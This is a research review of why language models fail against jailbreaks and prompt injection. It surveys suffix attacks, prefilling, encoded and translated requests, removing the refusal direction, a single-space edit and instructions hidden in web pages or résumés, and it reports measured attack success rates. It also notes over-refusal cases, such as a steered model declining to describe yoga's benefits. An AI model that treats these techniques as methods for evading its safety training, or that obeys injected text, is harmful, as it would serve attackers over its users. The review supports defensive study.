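# Robustness of language models to jailbreaks and prompt injection

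## What is a discrete edit, and how does it differ from a small perturbation?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Companies train these models to answer questions, carry out tasks and refuse requests that could cause harm. A model's robustness is how well this behaviour holds up when someone deliberately chooses input to break it. A *jailbreak* is a user's request worded so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants an instruction in a web page or an email so that a model reading it for somebody else acts on it.

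In both jailbreaks and prompt injection, the attacker edits text. These edits are discrete because they add or replace whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, and an edit can't go partway from one token to another. Most of what researchers know about the robustness of neural networks comes from image recognition, where the attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small to see. Theory and training methods for such continuous perturbations carry over only partially to language models, largely because of how these models take in text.

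### What a language model reads

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. The model then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, and it must hold the instructions, conversation, documents and reply so far.

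Someone typing into a chat page sees only part of this input. In the format described by *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025), a hidden system prompt opens the conversation and tells the model how to behave, and special delimiter tokens mark where a message ends and where the model's reply should start. This fixed pattern is called the chat template. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) writes the whole input as A ∥ X ∥ B, where ∥ means "followed by", the attacker controls X, and the application supplies A and B. Even when B is only the marker that opens the model's turn, it makes the attacker's job much harder by keeping them from writing the last tokens before the reply. But people who run a model on their own machine can put any token anywhere.

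Language models learn to refuse late in training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in text, much of it from the internet and some of it toxic. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers, and after that on human preferences. People score or rank alternative replies, and training makes the preferred ones more probable. Raters favor helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. A refusal is therefore a likely continuation of certain prompts, and no separate rule in the model enforces it. An attacker looks for a prompt that makes some other continuation more likely than a refusal.

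### Small perturbations of images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial example" to an image that a network gets wrong after a change that people can hardly see. Let x be the image, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, let f be the classifier and let r be the change. Their attack looks for the smallest r that produces a label l of the attacker's choosing:

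minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The norm ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. They still found a visually almost identical adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and the network labelled the altered pictures in the paper as ostriches.

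The attack works because it chooses the direction of the change, and the size of the change does not explain the damage. In tests on handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an account of why small changes suffice. Suppose that no pixel may move by more than ε, and consider a unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. Nothing visible has happened to any one pixel, but n is large in an image,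 so the total can be large too. For a whole network the same idea gives a one-step attack:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction to change each pixel so that the error rises fastest. An ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change how the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph.

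A classical adversarial example is an altered image within distance ε of the original image x. All the images within that distance form a *norm ball*. This definition has hardly changed in a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input x̃ with a very small ‖x − x̃‖. The bound is a proxy for the requirement that the altered image still show the same thing, which nobody can define exactly.

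### The same objective over different sets

Attacks on language models fit the same mathematical form. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training models to withstand attacks, states the attacker's objective roughly as follows:

maximise log P(y | x′) over all x′ in S(x)

The original input is x, the output the attacker wants is y, and S(x) is the *perturbation set*, which contains every altered input x′ the attacker may use. For a language model, y is a sequence of tokens, so log P(y | x′) is the sum of each token's log probability given x′ and the earlier tokens of y.

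A harmful answer could be worded in many ways, so it is hard to choose a single y. Carlini and colleagues instead targeted a short harmful opening. They found that a model that begins its reply harmfully continues that way without further intervention. Targeting the opening also takes much less computation, because one pass through the network gives the probability of a fixed opening, whereas checking a full reply requires generating it token by token.

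The attacks differ in S(x). In the table, ⊕ joins pieces of text, V is the vocabulary and E turns tokens into embeddings.

| Perturbation set | What the attacker may change | In symbols | Real text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding ball | The vectors of the request, within a distance ε | E(x) + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Generally not |
| Appended suffix | k extra tokens after a request that stays as it was | x ⊕ s, with s ∈ Vᵏ | Yes, often gibberish |
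| Rewordings | The whole request, so long as it asks for the same thing | x′ ∈ R(x) | Yes, usually fluent |
| Inserted instruction | A passage s inside data that the model reads; the user's request u stays as it was | u ⊕ d₁ ⊕ s ⊕ d₂ | Yes |

Perturbing embeddings within a ball is a method taken directly from image attacks. Every point in the ball is allowed, so the attacker can compute a gradient, take a small step along it, move the result back inside the ball if it has left, and repeat. This is also why researchers like to train against such perturbations, a method known as continuous adversarial training. However, the resulting vectors generally don't match any tokens, so nobody could type them.

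The other sets consist of real text, which can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A gradient can give a direction in embedding space, but the attacker has to jump to an actual token, and the probability of y may then be quite different from the gradient's estimate. The attacker can't try every suffix either, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰², suffixes of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual budget of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known suffix attack, as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The suffix set is also the simplest of the discrete sets because its length is fixed, whereas nobody can list R(x), and an inserted instruction can be as long as the document allows.

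Discrete edits also differ from small perturbations in how the size of a change relates to its effect on meaning. A small enough change to an image's pixels usually leaves it showing the same object, but text has no comparable threshold. A paraphrase may replace every token of a request without changing its meaning, while inserting "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning. A limit on the number of edited tokens would therefore exclude many attacks that matter and allow edits that turn the request into a different one.

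Carlini and colleagues encountered the search problem in 2023, when they let existing attacks choose up to 30 tokens and counted how often a model then produced a given toxic word or phrase. With the tokens placed after the question, the best attack succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an early model without safety training, and in 8% on Vicuna, a model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. The low rate on Vicuna may reflect weak attacks rather than successful fine-tuning, because the same attacks also failed in test cases built so that a successful input was guaranteed to exist. Models that accept images as well as text were easy to attack once the attacker could adjust pixels, which are a continuous input. Text search has improved since then. In the tests of *MIXAT*, GCG succeeded on 85% of harmful requests to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with no added defence. The models and goals differ,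 so the two rates are not comparable, but a failed search over text is weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Who attacks, and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get something the developer wants the model to withhold. Any harm falls on the public, if the output helps someone to hurt others, and on the developer whose rules the model broke. In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim. For example, a stranger could email an instruction to someone whose AI assistant reads and writes their email, and the assistant could follow it and send the user's private mail to the stranger. Nasr and colleagues list leaking data, deleting or altering files and sending unauthorised emails among the usual aims. Secrecy also matters more in prompt injection, because the instruction may have to escape the notice of the person whose assistant reads it, while a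 jailbreaker has only the provider to hide the prompt from.

Both attacks grew out of research on adversarial examples. Text attacks followed the image work within a few years. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on question answering and document classification from 2017 and on sentiment analysis from 2018. Many of these replaced individual words with near-synonyms, which fits the definition in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), an overview of threats to language models, of small changes that preserve meaning. In 2019 researchers found "universal triggers", token sequences that pushed a model towards a chosen prediction when joined to any input. OpenAI's later model GPT-3 followed written instructions, so an attacker could write instructions of their own. The security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of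 GPT-3* that it privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, coined the term "prompt injection", as the programmer Simon Willison acknowledged in a 2025 post. On 11 September Riley Goodside published examples in which a sentence submitted for translation told GPT-3 to ignore the translation task, and GPT-3 did. The next day Willison (2022) proposed the same term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and it stuck.

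He took it from SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. The analogy gives a test that differs slightly from asking who attacks whom. Under his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. By that test, the user of a translation service can also inject a prompt, with the service's operator as the victim. People still use the terms loosely. Willison (2024) complained of people who write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, OWASP's list of risks for language models and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue,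 both file jailbreaks under prompt injection. A product advertised as protecting against "prompt injection" may therefore have been built for either problem.

### Why the goal changes

The norm ball did a second job for images, apart from keeping the change invisible. The right label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", nothing has gone wrong, so a sensible definition has to keep the attacker close to the original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks remove this need, because a harmful output is unwanted whatever the prompt was. The two requirements look like this:

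- Image classifier: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Language model: the output is not harmful, for every x′.

The second line contains no x or ε because a jailbreak prompt does not have to resemble any original input. The attacker may use role play, a long conversation, a string of nonsense, or all of these together.

Some researchers conclude from this that language models may be easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. "Harmful" has no formal definition, the same knowledge can take many forms, and a user can split a dangerous question into parts that are each innocent. A model could also meet the requirement by refusing everything, so developers have to require useful answers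 to harmless requests too. The right output then depends on the input again, because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

In prompt injection, whether an action is correct still depends on who asked for it. Sending an email is right if the user requested it, but a security breach if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. The attacker's success is easier to check than in a jailbreak, since one can see whether the email was sent, but no list of forbidden outputs could define which actions are breaches.

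### Attack success rate and access

The standard measure of all this is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack gets the unwanted behaviour. With N test cases,

ASR = (number of cases in which the output shows the behaviour) / N

An evaluation needs a way to decide whether an output counts as unwanted. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for the target word, while many later evaluations use another language model as the judge. Results can also vary between runs because models usually sample their replies at random. Evaluators can count a case as broken if the probability of the unwanted output exceeds a chosen threshold, or they can turn the randomness off, as Carlini and colleagues did.

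An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the attack and the model. *MIXAT* tested six attacks on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, without added defences, and their success rates ranged from 22.5% to 82.5%. The *worst-case ASR*, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, was 90%. A real attacker can try one method after another, so the worst-case figure is closer to what a defender faces, although it covers only the attacks that were tested.

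Results also depend on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Weights.** The attacker has the model itself, can inspect its internal states and can compute gradients. This is the position of anyone who downloads an open-weight model.
- **Output scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities or raw scores that the model assigns to possible tokens, and so can see whether a change to the prompt helped a little.
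- **Text only.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else, like an ordinary user of a chat service.

Perturbing embeddings requires the first level of access, because a chat service accepts text and not vectors. Rewordings and inserted instructions work at all three levels. Even a suffix that the attacker computed with gradients is text once it is finished, so the attacker can try it on a model whose weights they have never seen. Results on images suggest that this can succeed. Szegedy and colleagues found that a fairly large share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Access to the model is separate from knowledge of its defences. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge, because it is designed against the defence under test.

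## Why do safety-trained models answer a harmful request once it is reworded?

Developers rely on models that are trained to refuse a harmful request to also refuse reworded versions of it, but the models often answer them. Researchers have looked for the reason in what training rewards, in which part of the answer training changes, and in the network's activity as it processes a request. Each explanation accounts for some of the failures but not all of them.

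### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes. One is *competing objectives*, in which a prompt sets a chat model's training to refuse against its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For instance, a user can dictate a cheerful opening for the reply. Training penalises the model for ignoring a harmless instruction like that, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening.

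*Mismatched generalisation* occurs when a model can follow a request in a form that its safety training never covered. This can happen because pre-training includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. Base64, for example, encodes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it during pre-training, but the safety examples probably contain none of it.

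They tried 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, models of spring 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced. The 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' own safety testing, and the researchers labelled the replies by hand. These are the shares of requests that got an on-topic answer:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 3% | 0% |
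| Dictated compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
| Dictated neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded request, encoded reply | 34% | 38% |
| The strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The paired rows are the best evidence for competing objectives. The neutral greeting still dictates how the response opens, and the reversed rules are still a list of rules, but neither conflicts with refusing, and the effect mostly disappears. The counts are small, though, since 22% of 32 requests is seven and 6% is two. On another 317 requests, which nobody had looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the three strongest methods worked for 96% of requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

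Evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, which gave it a weakness that the smaller model lacked. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't fix either mismatched generalisation or the conflict of objectives. A more capable model understands more forms of request, and safety training would have to cover all of them. The conflict of objectives comes from the training method. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, was trained with an objective that also rewarded staying close to its pre-trained behaviour.

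Training against known attacks did not help much. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. It seems to have learned to refuse the framing, and other kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. Mismatched generalisation can also be used to explain any successful attack after the fact, as something the training missed, so testing it requires a measure of coverage that doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeded. Researchers still build on the idea. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that methods a model resists individually can succeed in combination because the combination is further from the training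 data. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness, which applies when safety training includes a kind of harmful request but has too few examples for the model to keep refusing after small changes to the request.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied the answer instead of the request. They took a model before safety training (π_base) and after it (π_aligned), gave both a harmful request x and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer y, and compared the predictions for the next token:

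D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎) )

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they agree. Over 330 harmful requests, the divergence between a model's next-token predictions before and after safety training was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after them, both for Meta's Llama-2-7B and for Google's Gemma-7B. Safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins, which researchers call shallow alignment.

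A simple product explains why that is enough in ordinary use. If h is a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Once training has made a model very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, the full answer is improbable however likely the model would be to continue it. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on the model to stop partway through. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful help and then refuse, and preference training scores only the model's own replies, which soon nearly all start with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Starting replies with a refusal also reduced harmful answers from the Llama-2 model without safety training, from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

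Attackers can exploit the same dependence. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when its reply already began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it began with forty. Anyone who runs an open model can insert text at the start of its reply in this way, which is known as prefilling. A suffix attack such as GCG achieves a similar effect indirectly, by searching for tokens that make a compliant opening likely, and the model then continues from that opening.

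To train more deeply, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time the training text put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to break off. The attack success rates changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
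| GCG suffix, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

General helpfulness hardly suffered, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Prefilling almost stopped working, as expected, since the model was trained on exactly that situation. Suffix attacks lost 50% to 70% of their successes, so shallow safety training explains much of their effect, but not all. Qi and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the deeper training may succeed more often.

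Later work suggests that shallowness comes from how developers train the models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over three models, the staged schedule suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly, and it improved resistance to prefilling. But depth concerns what happens after an answer has gone wrong, so it doesn't explain why a model that refuses a request complies from the first token when the request is reworded. To explain that, researchers have looked inside the network.

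### The refusal direction

Between the embeddings and the output, a language model updates each token's vector layer by layer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

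r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each chat-template token that follows the instruction, then kept the one vector r that best controlled refusal on separate examples. With r̂ for the same vector scaled to length 1, they made two interventions on an activation h:

- **Removal:** h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, at every layer and every token.
- **Addition:** h′ = h + r, at the layer where they had found r.

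In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction r led the models to answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. With r added, a Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that refusal depends on the direction and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal. They don't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept that is easy to name.

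Removal barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, so refusal in these models is largely separable from the abilities it is meant to restrict. The intervention's effect varied with the model and the system prompt. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B answered 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, whereas the prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

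They also examined how a suffix attack affects the direction, using a single suffix on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix appended, the activation at the last token aligned with r about as weakly as it does for harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. The eight attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that normally contributed most to r had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is a plausible mechanism, but testing one suffix on one small model can't show that suffix attacks generally work this way.

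Later studies suggest that more than a single direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for concept cones, which are regions of directions in which every vector controls refusal. A cone contains all sums λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where the basis vectors b are perpendicular and no λ is negative. The study found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

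Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline. Some prompts were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and others asked for something the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. But adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

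So one direction is enough to switch safety refusals on or off, although the mechanism behind them has more parts. Researchers still use this direction to control refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts it by the same subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Because r comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, it could have been a measure of harmfulness that happens to trigger refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it.

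When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template tokens that follow the instruction, they resembled those for harmless ones. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and whether the model will refuse a few tokens later. Consistent with this, deleting the template tokens after the instruction cut refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B.

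The researchers also ran a causal test, because correlations like these don't show that the model uses the harmfulness signal. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm, so the correct answer was no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the request changed the model's answer to yes. Adding the refusal direction left it at no, which is also the word a refusal would use. One would not expect the two directions to produce different answers if they represented the same thing.

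Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so the model represents the request as harmful and answers it anyway. Information about harmfulness can also persist into the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless text at those tokens, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

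### Translation and a single space

Translating a harmful request requires no search and no knowledge of the model. It also helps test the mismatched generalisation explanation, which requires an independent measure of training coverage, because researchers know roughly which languages have little training data. In a study by Deng and colleagues, cited in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), requests in such languages drew unsafe output about three times as often as requests in widely used ones. For *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra translated 385 harmful requests into languages from four tiers of data availability and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

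The attack success rate on Llama averaged about 8% for the best-resourced languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and over 70% for the two lower-resource tiers. It reached 97% for Zulu and 100% for Yoruba. The average for the lowest tier was about 55% on Qwen and 35% on Aya. These rates probably overstate the harm, because any reply that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, including replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the figures don't apply to the large commercial models of 2026.

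Data availability is only part of the explanation, though. Aya answered 14% of the requests in Korean but 98% when the same Korean was written in Latin letters. Translating only the harmful part of an English request worked at a moderate to high rate in every tier.

Ifebi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to detect harmfulness from the activations. The classifiers succeeded for the upper three tiers, even in languages where the models often complied, but the activations didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction taken from English. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers fell to nearly chance level in the late layers. Translation therefore seems to cause two different failures. Either the harmfulness signal exists but doesn't trigger refusal, or the signal is missing. The evidence for the first failure is weaker than Zhao and colleagues' causal test, because detecting a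 signal with a classifier doesn't prove that the model could have used it.

A far smaller edit can have as large an effect. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered through an error in another experiment that a single space after the chat template made Vicuna-7B answer harmful requests. They tested 100 requests on several models and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase, a rule that agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 cases:

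| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Adding a space after the chat template's last token leaves the request unchanged. Lin and colleagues attribute the space's effect to tokenization. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space is rarely its own token. In a sample of web text, these separate spaces appeared most often before a number. With the space added, several models began their replies with a number, as if starting a list, which none of them did without it. A reply that starts this way skips the point where a refusal would normally appear. Ordinary users of a chat service can't add text after the template, and Lin and colleagues present the edit as a probe,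 not a practical attack.

### Which account predicts which failure

| Failure | Account that predicts it best | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated openings, bans on refusal phrases | Competing objectives | Why a dictated opening worked on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3 |
| Encodings, languages with little data | Mismatched generalisation | Why changing the script of a well-covered language matters so much |
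| Prefilled answers, a stray space after the template | Shallow alignment | Why Llama-2 and Llama-3 resist the space |
| Computed suffixes | Shallow alignment, with a weakened refusal direction | Why 18 to 19% still succeed after deeper training |

Shallow alignment alone does not explain how Llama-2 behaves. Prefilling breaks its safety training, which shows that the training is shallow, but the space has no effect. When safety training is shallow, changing the first token of the response is enough to lose the refusal, but whether a given edit changes that token depends on the model's tokenizer and training text.

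The refusal direction and the harmfulness signal describe the steps between safety training and a failure, but they do not predict new failures as the training-based accounts do. For a translated request, the likely sequence is that safety training had few examples in the language, so the activations move too little along the refusal direction, the first token is not a refusal, and nothing later in the answer makes the model refuse. No single experiment has followed all these steps in one model. The sequence does imply different repairs for different failures. Where the harmfulness signal survives, as in some jailbreaks, a developer can try to connect it to refusal or monitor it directly. If the harmfulness of a Yoruba request never registers in the activations, there is no signal to connect, and the training has to cover the language first.

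## Why do models obey instructions hidden in the text they read?

Refusal training gives little protection against prompt injection, because the injected instruction is often harmless in itself and may not trigger the harmfulness signal or the refusal direction. To reject it, a model has to recognize that it came from a web page and not from the user. Current models infer the source from the text and are often wrong.

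### One sequence of tokens

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as fetching web pages or sending emails. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the web page of a gardening club. Below the planting calendar, the club's secretary has asked members to end their replies to her with a short poem about tomatoes. The agent's input builds up like this:

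1. The software writes the developer's system prompt, which describes the assistant and its tools, after a marker for the system role.
2. It adds the user's request after a marker for the user role.
3. The model produces a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names the page to fetch. The software recognises the format and downloads the page.
4. The software adds the text of the page, including the secretary's line, after a marker for tool output.
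5. It adds the marker that opens the model's turn and runs the model on the whole sequence.

A plain summary is now a likely continuation. A summary followed by a poem is also plausible, because training has made the model likely to comply with requests, and the secretary's line is a request. The worst outcome here is an unwanted poem, but a stranger who can edit the page could ask for the user's files instead.

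Role markers are supposed to keep models from obeying instructions in the text they read. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which people typed so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing with another question. Developers later replaced the labels with special tokens that their own software inserts, which makes it hard for an outsider to add a real marker. But the network represents a marker as an embedding, like any other token, and the marker's effect on the tokens after it depends on what the model learned in training. Developers also train models to rank system text above user text and user text above tool output, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Models learn this ranking from examples too, and no component of the network enforces it.

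Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define the attack in terms of this joined-up input. An application has an instruction u and data d, and it returns f(u ⊕ d), the model's response to the two together. The attacker chooses another task, with an instruction s and possibly some data e, and uses a method A to build compromised data:

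d̃ = A(d, s, e)

The attack succeeds if the application, given u ⊕ d̃, accomplishes the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attacker can't change u and doesn't need to know its wording or which model the application uses. In the running example, u asks whether a job applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool, and d is the applicant's résumé. The applicant adds a line that makes the model answer yes, perhaps in white text on a white background.

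This definition puts no condition on s, which can be harmless. The words "instead of" are unnecessarily narrow, because an attacker who wants to steal data unnoticed would prefer an agent that also delivers the summary.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which it resembles. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the database may run any commands the input contains.

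Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's input fills the slot. The database can then treat the input only as a value, so if a visitor types a command into a name search, the database looks for a name matching that text. This works for every input, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

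*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no step that separates instructions from data. A database engine executes commands and stores values, whereas a language model uses all its input to predict the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions to data, or marking the data more clearly, adds the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it.

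David C calls the SQL comparison dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection will expect an equally complete fix, and he thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they should assume some attacks will succeed, limit what the system can do when that happens, and not use a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. Google's security team for generative AI has reached a similar view. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and left alone.

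The argument is strongest as a description of current models. It doesn't rule out a future model with a real data channel, or systems such as CaMeL, which separate instructions from data using ordinary software around the model. It also doesn't show how badly a given model confuses the two, which developers can measure.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, imagine a model g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a short extra request s, called a probe, and compare what happens when it sits in each place:

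sep(g) = E[ D( g(u, s ⊕ d), g(u ⊕ s, d) ) ]

D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and E averages over test cases. A model that perfectly separates instructions from data would answer the probe when it appears among the instructions and only process it when it appears in the data, so its score would be high. A model that joins its two inputs receives the same text, u ⊕ s ⊕ d, in both cases, so it can't behave differently and its score is zero.

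Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore wrote probes with a one-word answer that would hardly appear otherwise, which they call a witness. One task asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

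sep = (cases where the witness appears only when the probe is an instruction) / (all cases where the witness appears when the probe is an instruction)

A second score, utility, is the share of all cases in which the model answers the probe when the probe is placed among the instructions. The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items, which combine 100 handwritten probe-witness pairs with 300 kinds of task that GPT-4 derived from 30 handwritten ones. Since none of the nine models tested had a separate data input, the system prompt held the instructions and the user's message held the data. The table gives separation, then utility, for some of the models.

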